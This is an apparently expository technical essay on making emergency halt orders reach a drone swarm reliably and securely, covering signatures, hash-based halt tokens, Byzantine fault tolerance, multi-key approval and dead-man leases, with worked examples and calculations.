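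Ridges don't block a satellite's signal, because the transmitter is overhead, but the signal travels so far that it arrives much weaker than a nearby jammer's. At equal power, a signal from a satellite 550 km up arrives about 49 dB weaker than one from a jammer 2 km away, and a signal from geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, about 85 dB weaker. Satellites make up part of the difference by focusing their beams. A sky-facing antenna on top of the drone also picks up less from a jammer on the ground, though it helps less against one flying above the swarm. According to a note on drone swarms from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, adversaries can jam and imitate satellite signals more easily because the signals are weak.

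Optical links use narrow beams, which makes them hard to intercept and much harder to jam than radio, according to the same note. But the beam has to point at its target, and fog or a ridge will block it. Some drones already carry optical equipment, mainly for links to the ground, while links between drones in flight are at an early stage. The note's most useful idea for a halt order is to have a single expensive drone direct many cheap ones, each fitted with a simple, low-data-rate optical receiver. A halt order needs very little data, and the cheap drones need optical transmitters only if the operator wants a reply by the same route.

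Sound suits some vehicles better than others. Underwater vehicles already rely on it because radio hardly penetrates seawater. In air, a siren takes about three seconds to cover a kilometre, and a microphone on a multirotor has to pick it out from the rotor noise. Sound could serve as a backup for ground robots at short range. Whatever the channel, the vehicle still has to verify that the signal came from the operator, which it can't do from a siren or flare alone.

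Militaries are both improving drones' communication links and reducing their reliance on them. The Hoover Institution's note says that US drones stayed in constant contact with other aircraft during recent operations against Iran, while many of the drones in Ukraine operate largely on their own, often without satellite navigation. *Military drones and ways they communicate* (Laskov, 2026) mentions reports that Russia has fitted its Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones with mesh networking. Neither source gives figures for how often an order arrives under jamming.

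Military radios also use low power, directional antennas and short bursts so that an enemy can't detect or locate them, but each decibel cut from the signal is a decibel less margin against a jammer. A halt order is a good occasion to give up concealment for a stronger signal. A drone that normally transmits at a hundredth of its full power gains 20 dB when it relays the order at full power, so a jammer of the same strength has to come ten times closer to break the link.

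## Forged, suppressed and false halt orders

Unlike a jammer, a compromised unit works from inside the swarm. The other drones treat it as a peer, and some of them may receive all their messages through it.

Suppose that drone 23 in the valley is compromised. It is one of the twenty drones in range of the station, and several drones farther up normally get the station's messages from it. It can interfere with a halt order in five ways:

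- Forge: it invents an order that the operator never sent.
- Alter: it changes a genuine order, for example from "land now" to "land at 18:00".
- Replay: it records a genuine order and sends it again later.
- Delay: it holds the order back until it is no longer useful.
- Drop: it never passes the order on.

Cryptography stops attackers from forging or altering halt orders and limits replay, but it can't stop them from delaying or dropping orders. If drone 23 doesn't forward an order, drone 57 can't recover it by calculation and has to receive it by a route that avoids drone 23.

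### Signatures, numbers and expiry times

The station computes a signature for each order from its private key and the order's exact content. Every drone carries the matching public key and uses it to check that the signature belongs to the order. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. Changing even one bit of the order makes the check fail, so altering an order achieves no more than dropping it.

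A secret key shared by the whole swarm would make messages shorter, but any drone that can check an order with a shared key can also create one. An adversary who captured one drone could then command the other 99. If the drones hold only the public key, capturing one doesn't help an adversary forge an order.

A signature never stops being valid, so it doesn't prevent replay. Drones mostly prevent it by obeying only the highest-numbered order they have seen, because only the station can sign a higher number. But a drone that has missed recent orders is still vulnerable. Suppose the operator sends halt order 7 at 14:05 and restart order 8 at 14:30, and drone 57 misses both behind its ridge. At 15:00, drone 23 flies up and sends it order 7. The order is genuine and its number is higher than any drone 57 has seen, so drone 57 lands.

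An expiry time prevents this replay if drone 57's clock is roughly right. If order 7 expired at 14:20, drone 57 ignores it at 15:00. But expiry also makes it easier to block a halt order by delaying it. If the order is valid for 60 seconds, drone 23 or a jammer only has to delay it for 61. The station can keep issuing fresh copies, but a drone that carries the order across a communications gap may need two minutes to get there. It is therefore safer to keep a halt order valid until the planned end of the flight. A replayed order may then sometimes stop a drone that missed the restart, but that is usually better than a genuine halt order expiring on its way.

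### A one-use halt token

A halt can also work without a signature:

1. Before launch, the operator's computer picks a random 128-bit number x, the halt token, and keeps it secret.
2. It computes h = H(x) and stores h on every drone. H is a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but which nobody knows how to reverse.
3. To halt the swarm, the station broadcasts x.
4. A drone that receives a candidate token computes its hash. If the result equals h, the drone passes x on and stops.

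The halt order is the release of x, a preimage of h. An adversary who takes apart a captured drone finds h but still has to guess x. At a trillion guesses a second, trying all 2^128 possibilities would take about 10^19 years.

The token is a fifth as long as the 640-bit signed order in the jamming calculations, so at 10,000 chips per bit it takes 0.13 seconds to send instead of 0.64. Checking it takes a single hash, which a very simple processor can compute, so a flood of false tokens wastes little of a drone's time. Once the operator has released x, anyone can repeat it without causing harm, and even a compromised drone that does so helps spread the halt.

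However, the token can't carry any other information, such as the stopping time that a close formation needs, and "hover" and "land" need separate tokens. Each token also works only once, so a designer who expects up to ten halts has to store ten hashes on each drone. A drone that missed both a halt and the restart after it would still accept the old token, as drone 57 accepted order 7, unless the designer stored an expiry time with the hash.

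Someone who steals x before its release can stop the swarm once but can't steer or restart it. This is a good reason to keep the means of halting separate from the keys for ordinary commands.

### Restart orders

A forged restart can be more dangerous than a forged halt. Once a swarm has landed, people walk up to the drones to collect them, and a forged restart would start the rotors near them. It would also undo the halt, so delivering the halt order reliably is not enough if someone else can cancel it.

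Restart orders therefore need stricter rules. The operator should sign each one, name the halt it cancels, and set it to expire after perhaps 30 seconds. An order that cancels halt 7 then can't cancel halt 9, and a copy that drone 23 has held back soon becomes useless. The short expiry time does little harm, because a drone that misses the restart stays on the ground until the operator tries again.

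In the safest design, units cannot be restarted by radio, and a person has to press a switch on each one. That is practical for ground robots in a yard, but not for 100 drones scattered along a flooded valley.

### How many separate paths the order needs

How well a network tolerates units that lie or stay silent depends heavily on whether messages are signed. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked when a commander's order can reach a group that includes traitors. They required all loyal units to obey the same order, even if the commander is a traitor. If the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

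Without signed messages, three units can't guarantee agreement on an order if even one of them is compromised. Suppose drone A hears "halt" from the station, while drone B reports that the station told it to continue. Either B is lying or the station sent the two drones different orders, and A can't tell which. A must obey the station if B is lying, and since it can't rule that out, it has to obey whatever order it hears directly. By the same reasoning, so does B. A compromised station can then make one drone halt and the other continue.

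The argument extends to larger groups. If 3f units could reach agreement despite f traitors, three units could each simulate a third of the group and solve the three-unit case, which is impossible. Agreement therefore requires more than 3f units, so a station and 99 drones can tolerate at most 33 traitors among them.

That result assumes that all units can communicate directly. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) covers networks with missing links and finds that f must also be less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of units whose removal splits the network. If the connectivity is 2f + 1, any two units are joined by at least 2f + 1 paths that share no relays.

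The limit of 3f applies because the station itself might lie. If the station is honest, whether its halt order gets through depends only on the paths. Dolev (1981) proved in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that an honest sender can get a message through by sending one copy along each of 2f + 1 separate paths. The receiver accepts a message when f + 1 copies agree. At most f paths contain a compromised relay, so at least f + 1 true copies arrive and at most f false ones, which are too few to be accepted.

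A compromised relay might still pretend that its false copies came by many different paths. To prevent this, each relay in Dolev's scheme adds to a message the name of the neighbour it came from, then passes it on. Drone 23's honest neighbours would add "23" to everything they received from it, so all its copies would count as one. This assumes that a drone can always tell which neighbour is transmitting, which is hard to ensure over radio without keys.

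The diagram shows three separate paths from the station to drone D, with one compromised relay:

```
             +--- A (honest) --------+
             |                       |
  Station ---+--- B (compromised) ---+--- D
             |                       |
             +--- C (honest) --------+
```

Without signatures, D receives "halt" from A and C and "continue" from B. The two matching halt messages meet the f + 1 threshold for f = 1, so D halts. If C were missing, D would receive one of each and couldn't tell which was false. With signatures, D can halt on A's validly signed order alone, because B can deliver only the same order or a message that D will reject.

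Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, the honest units only need to form a connected network, however many units are compromised. One path of honest relays is enough to deliver the order. If f units are compromised, f + 1 separate paths guarantee such a path, because the compromised units can't be on all of them. *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree* (Dwork, Peleg and colleagues, 1986) notes that agreement needs a connectivity of f + 1 even without malicious failures. Signatures therefore reduce the number of paths needed against lying relays to the number needed against dead ones.

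| Compromised units (f) | Units needed for agreement without signatures | Separate paths without signatures | Separate paths with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 25 | 17 | 9 |

A drone outside the station's range can't have more separate paths to the station than it has neighbours. With nine neighbours, it can be sure of getting a genuine order despite at most four compromised units if orders are unsigned, or eight if they are signed. It may tolerate far fewer if the paths share drones closer to the station. For example, if only two drones connect the upper valley to the lower one, the upper valley has two separate paths, which can't protect it against even one compromised unit unless orders are signed. Signed orders can still get through if one of the linking drones is compromised, but if both are, they can cut off the upper valley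 completely.

The path through honest drones may also be longer. If the detour around drone 23 takes seven hops instead of four, the order takes 3.5 seconds to arrive at half a second per hop. A designer who promises a deadline has to base it on the longer path.

All these figures depend on f, which nobody knows in advance. A drone that checks signatures doesn't need a value for f, but one that counts unsigned copies has to be programmed with one. If that value is too low, the drone may accept a forged order, and if it is too high, the drone may never collect enough copies of a genuine one.

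Comparing paths can also help find the relay that is dropping orders. In *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025), robots set up backup paths to a leader before anything went wrong. They compared the data arriving by both paths and, if the main path looked faulty, switched to the backup until the fault cleared. The tests used formations of 20 robots with faulty position data and assumed that the leader was sound. Drones could compare halt numbers in the same way. If one path has been delivering number 7 for ten seconds and another still delivers 6, some relay on the second path is slow, cut off or compromised.

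### Accepting what enough neighbours repeat

Units that can't check signatures can still protect themselves by counting neighbours instead of whole paths. In this approach, known as certified propagation, the units assume that at most t units in any one neighbourhood are compromised. Chiu-Yuen Koo proposed the following version for radio networks in 2004:

1. The source broadcasts its message, and each unit in range accepts the first version it hears.
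2. Each unit that has accepted a message repeats it once.
3. Any other unit accepts a message when t + 1 of its neighbours have repeated it.

No honest unit can accept a false message under this rule. The first to do so would have needed t + 1 neighbours to repeat it. At least one of those neighbours would be honest and would have accepted the message earlier, which is a contradiction. However, some units may never receive enough repeats to accept any message.

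Bhandari and Vaidya (2005), in *On Reliable Broadcast in a Radio Network*, calculated how many compromised units a radio network can tolerate. In their model, units sit on a square grid and each broadcast reaches every unit within r steps horizontally and vertically. A neighbourhood then contains (2r + 1)² units, and reliable broadcast is possible only if fewer than r(2r + 1)/2 of them, just under a quarter, are compromised. With r = 2, the limit is four compromised units out of 25. The limit is about a quarter because a unit at the edge of the informed area has informed neighbours on only one side. These make up about half of its neighbourhood, and the honest ones among them must outnumber the compromised ones.

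Reaching this limit takes a more elaborate protocol, in which units also pass on reports of what their neighbours have accepted. Bhandari and Vaidya's proof that Koo's simple rule succeeds covers only up to 2r²/3 compromised units, or two out of 25. If the faulty units merely stop working, the network can tolerate nine out of 25.

Deception is harder over radio than in a wired network, because all of a unit's neighbours hear the same broadcast, so the unit can't send each one a different message. But Bhandari and Vaidya assume that no unit can impersonate another or cause collisions. Koo and colleagues later showed that the limit stays the same if compromised units can do both, as long as each can do so only a known number of times.

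Certified propagation adds no protection to a signed halt order and can block it. One genuine copy is enough proof, and a drone that waits for more may wait forever. Even with t = 1, the order would stop at the first drone with only one informed neighbour, and a swarm in a narrow valley is likely to have such a drone.

The rule is useful for claims that no operator has signed. Suppose the drones have to keep clear of a helicopter that only some of them can see. If each drone responds only when three neighbours report the helicopter, two compromised neighbours can't trigger a false alarm on their own.

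### Experiments with lying robots

Researchers have tested several ways for a swarm to find and exclude compromised robots. The tests involve false measurements rather than suppressed halt orders, but they show how quickly a swarm can identify a compromised robot and how often it excludes uncompromised ones by mistake.

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which robots accuse one another. Each robot signs its messages with an identity that a central authority issued before the start. A robot that observes a peer misbehaving, for example by reporting a target where there is none, broadcasts a signed accusation. The paper assumes that honest robots accuse only compromised ones, so any accusation means that the accuser, the accused or both are compromised.

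Each robot then pairs as many accusers with robots they accused as it can, without using any robot twice, and ignores the measurements of every robot in a pair. Since each pair contains at least one compromised robot, the scheme ignores at most one honest robot for each compromised one. If there are enough suitable accusations, it ignores all the compromised robots. With F compromised robots, it needs a connectivity of F + 1, whereas an established method that discards the highest and lowest values needs 2F + 1.

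In a simulation, 200 honest robots tracked a moving target while 100 compromised ones reported false positions. The honest robots had blocked all 100 after about 400 time steps. The older method failed at both settings Wardega and colleagues tried. When they set it to tolerate 100 compromised robots, news of the target couldn't spread, and when they set it to tolerate 15, the compromised robots never lost their influence. The new scheme also blocked all 45 compromised robots in a clock-setting task with 100 honest ones, but before they were blocked, the compromised robots could push clocks 1,000 time steps ahead. The scheme assumes that honest robots never make a false accusation, which is optimistic for drones with imperfect sensors.

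*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a swarm that had to estimate what share of a floor was white. The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record that each robot stores and none can secretly rewrite. To submit an estimate, a robot had to pay with crypto tokens, a digital credit unrelated to halt tokens. Software on the blockchain rewarded estimates close to the group's average and rejected outliers, so robots that kept lying ran out of crypto tokens and could no longer submit estimates.

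In tests with 24 physical robots, up to nine always reported 0% white, when the true figure was 25%. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of all 24 reports would have been about nine points too low. The researchers ran each setting five times with physical robots and 20 times in simulation, with up to 120 simulated robots. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer when more robots sent false reports, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated false reporting could get around their rules.

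A later paper, *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), included such cleverer liars in experiments on swarms that new robots can join during a mission. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group in which software on a blockchain enforces the voting rules. The members voted on which robots to expel, and a robot had to leave if it appeared on at least half of the submitted lists of suspects and received at least five votes. The "smart" liars reported values 9 percentage points below the average, just inside the earlier scheme's 10-point limit.

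The most important setting was how long a newcomer had to wait before it could vote. In one simulated experiment, 12 honest robots faced a stream of newcomers that were all malicious. When newcomers could vote after submitting one valid estimate, they voted out the honest robots, and the malicious share reached 100%. When they had to submit ten, the malicious share rose as high as 80% but fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding malicious robots. The researchers ran each setting ten times in simulation but only once with physical robots. The swarms also expelled some honest robots, particularly when the malicious robots were smart.

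The simulated robots checked for liars about every eight minutes, and a vote then stayed open for five blocks of at least 15 seconds each, which is far too slow for an emergency stop. A swarm might use such a vote to choose which peers to trust as relays, but a signed halt order should be valid even if a robot that the others have blocked delivers it.

### Units that ignore the order

A drone with a compromised controller can receive the halt order, check the signature, send back a validly signed "landed" message, and keep flying. Signatures, tokens and separate paths get the order to uncompromised drones and protect them from false orders, but they can't make a compromised drone halt.

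When Zakir and colleagues' swarm votes to expel a robot, the others stop using its information, but a malicious robot can refuse to drive away. Stopping it takes something its controller can't override, such as independent cut-off hardware or physical force. Wardega and colleagues cite a proposal in which honest robots surround a misbehaving one and block its way. That might work for slow ground robots, but it is a bad idea for drones in a helicopter's path.

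A halt at least makes it easier to spot a drone that hasn't complied. Once the others have landed, any drone still in the air is cut off, broken or compromised, and the helicopter pilot has far fewer drones to look out for.

### The halt as a weapon

Making a swarm easier to halt also makes it easier for an adversary to halt. If the swarm is over floodwater, a single false halt message could destroy all 100 drones and would end the search for survivors. Requiring several people to approve a halt makes a false one harder to trigger, but it also makes a genuine one more likely to fail.

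Suppose three people each hold a key. Each key has a 1% chance of being held by a thief during the mission, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when the operator needs it, perhaps because its holder is out of radio range. If these events are independent, the rates are as follows.

| Keys required | Chance that thieves can cause a false halt | Chance that a genuine halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key (1 of 1) | 1% | 10% |
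| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

With 1 of 3, thieves need only one key, so the false-halt rate is 1 − 0.99³, and a genuine halt fails only if all three keys are unavailable, with probability 0.1³. With 2 of 3, thieves need at least two keys, so the false-halt rate is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, and a genuine halt fails if at least two are unavailable. With 3 of 3, a single missing key blocks a genuine halt, so it fails more than a quarter of the time, which is unacceptable for an emergency stop.

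Requiring 2 of 3 keys is better than a single key in both respects. The choice between 1 of 3 and 2 of 3 depends on how harmful each kind of failure is and on the probability, q, that a mission needs a halt. Going from 2 of 3 to 1 of 3 raises the risk of a false halt by 2.94 percentage points and lowers the risk that a needed halt fails by 2.7 points, so accepting any one key is better if q times the harm of a failed halt is more than about 1.09 times the harm of a false one. If one mission in 20 needs a halt, a failed halt has to be at least 22 times as harmful as a false one. That is plausible in the valley, where a failed halt could bring down a helicopter with its crew and a false one would lose some drones and delay the search, but it may not be for a swarm carrying medicine through hostile territory.

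These rates are too optimistic if the keys aren't independent. If all three are in one safe, a burglar can steal them all at once, and the false-halt rate with 2 of 3 rises from 0.03% to 1%. If all three holders are beside the same ground station, one jammer may cut them all off. The keys should be kept in different places and, if possible, their holders should use different transmitters.

Halt tokens make this easy to set up. Each holder has a different token, every drone stores all three hashes, and a drone stops once it receives as many valid tokens as the rule requires. The holders don't have to contact one another first, so a drone could receive one token from the station and another from the helicopter a minute later.

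The number of keys required can vary by command. One key could make the swarm hover for two minutes, while landing in the water would take two. A thief with one key could then interrupt the search but not sink the drones. Restarting should also take two keys, since a failed restart usually only delays the search. The restart order should cancel any misused key, because a thief could otherwise halt the swarm again as soon as it took off.

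In the valley, the operator, a safety officer at a second station, and the helicopter crew would be sensible key holders. The crew have the most to lose and can transmit from overhead. If one key is enough to halt the swarm, adding many more holders would be a mistake. With ten holders, the chance that thieves have at least one key rises to 9.6%, while the chance that all the keys are unavailable is already only 0.1% with three. Other people can ask a key holder to stop the swarm. A manufacturer's master key would be even worse, since a single theft would endanger every swarm the company had sold.

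### Whether drones may halt one another

The best argument for letting drones halt one another is that a drone may detect its neighbour drifting towards the helicopter long before the operator does, and may be the only one in range. But if any drone can halt the whole swarm, an adversary needs to compromise only one to force a false halt. If each of 100 drones has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 63%. Requiring three drones to agree lowers the chance of a false halt to about 8%, but a flaw in shared firmware could still let an adversary compromise all three.

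Zakir and colleagues suggest that people overseeing a self-governing swarm set the conditions for an emergency pause in advance and keep the right to intervene, while the robots handle routine decisions. They also discuss letting a small group of trusted robots jointly approve expulsions, but warn that its members could collude to expel honest robots or protect malicious ones.

Wardega and colleagues' blocklist scheme may block one honest robot for each compromised one, which is tolerable because a blocked robot keeps moving and forwarding messages. If robots halted their peers instead of blocking them, 100 compromised robots could stop up to 100 of the 200 honest ones in the experiment by accusing them.

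Some accusations can be proved from signed messages. Lamport and colleagues point out that a commander who signs two contradictory orders is exposed, because nobody else could have produced both signatures. Similarly, if a drone signs two reports that place it a kilometre apart at the same moment, anyone who holds both can show that it is faulty or compromised. Peers could reasonably be allowed to halt a drone on such evidence, since a liar can't fabricate it against an honest drone whose key is safe.

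Most dangerous behaviour leaves no such proof. For example, a drone that drifts off course may still report its position accurately. Its neighbours can still move away from it, land if they have to, and alert the operator. If they are allowed to halt it, the halt should affect only that drone, require several nearby witnesses, and end after a short time unless a key holder confirms it.

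## Stopping without a message

A drone that no halt order can reach will keep flying unless it is designed to stop when it loses contact. If each drone flies on a lease that expires unless the station renews it, the operator can halt the swarm by no longer sending renewals. A renewal lost in transmission also brings the drone closer to stopping. The US Army Research Laboratory's kill switch, by contrast, leaves the power on when its link fails.

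Railways use the same principle in the dead-man's handle, which stops a train when the driver lets go. The electronic equivalent is a dead-man timer, which stops the machine when a countdown runs out. A regular signal, called a heartbeat, restarts the countdown. A heartbeat shows only that some machine is still transmitting. The station's radio could keep sending heartbeats after the operator's screen has frozen, so the station should send them only while the operator's console is working.

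### From file servers to swarms

The computing version of the idea comes from Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989). A later review on emptysqua.re, also titled *Leases*, describes the paper as apparently "ground zero" for timed leases in distributed systems. The paper addresses a problem in an office network where workstations kept copies of files from a central server. If the server changed a file while a workstation was cut off, the workstation would unknowingly keep using the old copy.

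Gray and Cheriton's server gives each workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds on its copy of a file. Before changing the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to run out. The workstation may then no longer use its copy without checking with the server. A crashed or disconnected workstation can therefore delay a change by at most ten seconds.

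For files that many workstations read and that rarely change, the server regularly broadcasts an extension of all the leases. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire, without contacting leaseholders for approval or keeping a list of them. An operator who halts a swarm by withholding renewals is doing the same thing.

Waiting for the leases to expire also gives the operator some of the confirmation that a halt order can't. Once the last lease has expired, every drone with a working timer and intact software has begun to stop, even if none can reply. The operator still can't rule out a compromised drone or a broken timer.

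Gray and Cheriton found that short leases were good enough for files. In their measurements, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of its level without leases, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. A workstation whose lease runs out only has to request another, but a drone may land in a river, so the lease length for a swarm has to be calculated separately.

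### How a swarm lease works

A lease for the 100 drones in the valley could work like this:

1. Issue: once a second, the station creates a renewal that contains a number, the time of issue and the length of the lease.
2. Signature: the station signs the renewal, as it would a halt order.
3. Relay: each drone passes on the newest renewal it has, without changing it.
4. Renewal: a drone that receives a newer renewal moves its expiry time to the time of issue plus the length of the lease.
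5. Expiry: when a drone's clock reaches the expiry time, the drone starts its fallback, such as hovering or landing.

Renewals use far more of the radio channel than a single halt order, which matters when the station has to spread its signal to resist jamming. At 10,000 chips per bit, one 640-bit signed renewal a second would occupy the channel 64% of the time, not counting relays by the drones.

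A hash chain shortens each renewal to the length of a halt token. Before launch, the station picks a random 128-bit number and hashes it repeatedly, once for each second of the planned flight. It stores the final result on every drone and then releases the earlier values in reverse order, one per second. A drone hashes each new value and checks that the result matches the last value it stored. If it has missed five renewals, it hashes six times. A value's place in the chain gives its time of issue. The chain ends when the planned flight does, so nobody can extend the flight.

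### The longest time to stop

Suppose the operator decides to halt the swarm just after the station has issued a renewal. A drone that receives this renewal may fly for the whole length of the lease, L. Its clock may lag behind the station's by up to ε, which adds the same amount. The drone then has to brake from speed v at a deceleration of a. The longest time to stop is therefore

T = L + ε + v/a

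With a 15-second lease, a clock error of 0.1 seconds, a speed of 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, T is 15 + 0.1 + 2, or 17.1 seconds. The drone covers up to 151 metres before it brakes and another 10 metres while braking.

The allowance of 0.1 seconds is realistic even without satellite time. If the crew sets a clock at take-off and it runs slow by 50 parts per million, it loses 0.075 seconds in 25 minutes.

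The formula has no term for relay delay because the drone counts from when the station issued the renewal. If the drone counted from when the renewal arrived, the longest delay in the network would add to T. Four hops at half a second each would add two seconds, and a drone carrying the renewal across a gap could add two minutes.

If each renewal allowed 15 seconds of flight from the time it arrived, a compromised relay could keep a drone flying for hours after the operator stopped issuing them. Suppose drone 57 gets all its messages through drone 23, and the station issues 600 renewals in the ten minutes before the operator stops. Drone 23 passes on one every 15 seconds, in order, so it has delivered 40 and kept 560. Those 560 would permit another 2 hours and 20 minutes of flight. Checking signatures and sequence numbers would not reveal the delay, because the signatures would all be genuine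 and each number would be higher than the last. If drone 57 instead counts from the time of issue, each renewal expires 15 seconds after the station issues it, even if drone 23 holds it back.

Drones without synchronized clocks can still time their leases safely if they request each renewal. Drone 57 sends a request containing a random number and notes the time on its own clock. The station includes that number in its signed reply, which proves that it issued the reply after the request. The drone counts the lease from when it sent the request, so its permission ends slightly early. The drones' clocks don't have to agree as long as they run at nearly the right speed. However, each of the 100 drones needs a working link back to the station, whereas one broadcast containing a time serves them all.

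The drone and the station should allow for clock error in opposite directions. *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025) gives the modern rule for databases, in which the holder treats the lease as over a little early and the machine that granted it waits a little longer. With a 15-second lease and an allowance of 0.1 seconds, a drone gives up its permission after 14.9 seconds on its own clock. The station waits 15.1 seconds plus the braking time before the operator tells the helicopter pilot that the drones have stopped.

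Drones that rely on leases stop at different times, because they won't all have received the same last renewal. If half of all renewals are lost, about half the drones will have received the final one, another quarter will have missed it but received the one before, and so on. Among 100 drones, the first stops about seven seconds before the last, which is dangerous in a close formation.

The station can reduce this danger by making all leases expire at the same time. It divides time into 15-second periods and, throughout each period, repeats permission for the next one. When the operator stops granting permission, all drones with the latest permission stop at the same period boundary. This lengthens the guaranteed stopping time, because the drones may fly for almost 30 seconds if the operator decides to stop just after the station has granted the next period. A drone that missed all the repeats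 for one period still stops while its neighbours fly on.

### The price in false halts

A lease causes a false halt when a drone misses so many renewals in a row that its permission runs out. Suppose the station renews every second, each drone misses half the renewals, and losses are independent. With a 15-second lease, a false halt requires one received renewal followed by 15 missed ones. For each drone, the probability that this sequence begins in a given second is 0.5 × 0.5^15. Multiplying by 100 drones and 3,600 seconds gives about 5.5 false halts an hour.

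For n drones, a loss rate of p, an interval of τ seconds and k renewals per lease, the number of false halts per hour is

n × (3,600/τ) × (1 − p) × p^k

| Lease | False halts per hour | Longest time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 176 | 12.1 s |
| 15 s | 5.5 | 17.1 s |
| 20 s | 0.17, or one in about 6 hours | 22.1 s |
| 30 s | 0.00017, or one in about 6,000 hours | 32.1 s |

At this loss rate, each extra second of lease halves the number of false halts. Extending the lease from 15 to 30 seconds almost eliminates them but nearly doubles the longest time to stop. If every false halt means a landing in floodwater, a swarm with a 15-second lease would lose two or three drones in a 26-minute flight.

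Delay raises the false-halt rate. A renewal that takes two seconds to reach the top of the valley is valid for only 13 more seconds when it arrives. A drone there stops after missing 13 renewals instead of 15, so its false-halt rate is four times as high.

If message losses are independent, renewing more often is better than lengthening the lease. Two renewals a second with a 15-second lease give 30 chances to receive one before the lease expires. The false halt rate is then about one in 3,000 hours, and the longest time to stop is still 17.1 seconds.

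Real message losses come in runs, though, and then extra renewals may achieve nothing. If drone 57's link repeatedly fails for a minute and then works for 20 seconds, a 15-second lease expires in every cycle, causing 45 false halts an hour however often the station renews. Only a lease longer than a minute prevents them. A designer should therefore measure the longest silences in trials and base the lease length on them.

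### How a jammer can use the lease

A jammer can stop a swarm that depends on a 15-second lease by blocking renewals for only 15 seconds, so the difficulty of jamming continuously does little to protect the swarm. Keeping an order-based swarm flying takes sustained jamming, because the jammer has to block every copy of the halt order for as long as the operator keeps sending it.

Partial jamming can also cause frequent false halts. A drone with a 15-second lease has a false halt about once in 18 hours at a 50% loss rate, but about every two and a half minutes if jamming raises the loss rate to 80%. An operator might blame the halts on poor radio conditions and not look for a jammer.

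The best design for most swarms combines a halt order with a lease. When the links work, the order stops the drones in a few seconds. The lease only has to stop the drones that the order can't reach, so it can be much longer. With a two-minute lease, a jammer has to block all messages for two minutes to cause a false halt, and it can delay a genuine halt by at most two minutes plus the clock allowance and the braking time. In the valley, the operator would have to give the order at least that long before the helicopter arrives, or keep the helicopter out until then.

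A lease renewal must not cancel a halt order. A drone might receive a halt order and then a renewal that the station issued before the halt order. The drone should stay halted until a restart order arrives, even if its lease is still valid.

### When clocks or keys are compromised

Only some clock errors are dangerous. Gray and Cheriton point out that a workstation with a slow clock can keep using a file after its lease has expired, and that a server with a fast clock can change the file too soon. In the valley, a drone with a slow clock flies for too long, and a fast clock at the station could lead the operator to send in the helicopter early. A fast clock on a drone only causes false halts.

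An adversary who can change the drones' clocks can make them stop too late or too early. If the drones take their time from satellite navigation, false signals that set their clocks back by ten minutes extend every lease by ten minutes. Signals that set the clocks forward by a minute make a 15-second lease expire at once on every drone. The lease timer should run on an internal clock that the crew sets before take-off and that no radio signal can change. A drone that reboots in flight should treat its lease as expired, because its timer may no longer be accurate.

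A thief who has the renewal key can keep the swarm running after the operator has stopped renewing, whereas a stolen halt token can only stop it. The station should therefore sign halt orders with a different key, and each drone should have a latest landing time, fixed before launch, that no renewal can extend. If a drone can receive only the thief's messages, the genuine halt order won't reach it, and it will keep flying until that landing time unless the thief stops renewing.

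Sharing the authority to renew has the opposite effect from sharing the authority to halt. If any one of three stations can renew the lease, the swarm can keep operating after losing two, but it halts only when all three stop renewing. If the drones need renewals from all three, any one station can halt the swarm by withholding its renewal, but a breakdown at any one station will also halt it.

### What a drone does after expiry

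A drone whose lease has expired is usually out of contact, so it has to carry out its fallback alone. The table compares four fallbacks for a drone that is flying 60 metres up at 10 metres per second, 4 kilometres from the station, and that descends at 3 metres per second.

| Fallback | Time after expiry | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 2 s to stop | Working navigation and enough battery | The drone is still in the helicopter's way |
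| Land on the spot | About 22 s | Suitable ground | The drone may land in water or on people |
| Return to the station | Nearly 7 min | Working navigation and a clear route | Drones may collide or cross the helicopter's path |
| Finish a bounded manoeuvre | The manoeuvre's own time limit | A limit that the designers set in advance | Other units may not expect the movement |

Hovering before landing makes false halts much less disruptive. A drone that has lost contact for 20 seconds can hover, receive the next renewal and resume its survey. If no renewal arrives within 30 seconds of hovering, it lands. For a helicopter pilot, however, the halt is complete only after the landing. With a 15-second lease, that takes about 67 seconds: 15.1 for the lease and clock error, 2 for braking, 30 for hovering and 20 for the descent.

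Finishing a manoeuvre is sensible when stopping halfway would be worse. A ground robot that loses contact on a level crossing should drive off the tracks, and a fixed-wing aircraft on its final approach should land. Designers have to limit how long the manoeuvre can last, because a rule to finish the current task could otherwise let a robot complete its entire survey before stopping. They also have to include the maximum manoeuvre time in the stopping guarantee.

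In *Safe open-loop strategies for handling intermittent communications in multi-robot systems*, Mayya and Egerstedt (2017) calculate such a limit for robots under a central controller. With each velocity command, the controller sends a safe time horizon, a period during which the robot is certain not to collide with another robot. If communication fails, the robot continues at the last commanded velocity for that period. They tested the method in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots.

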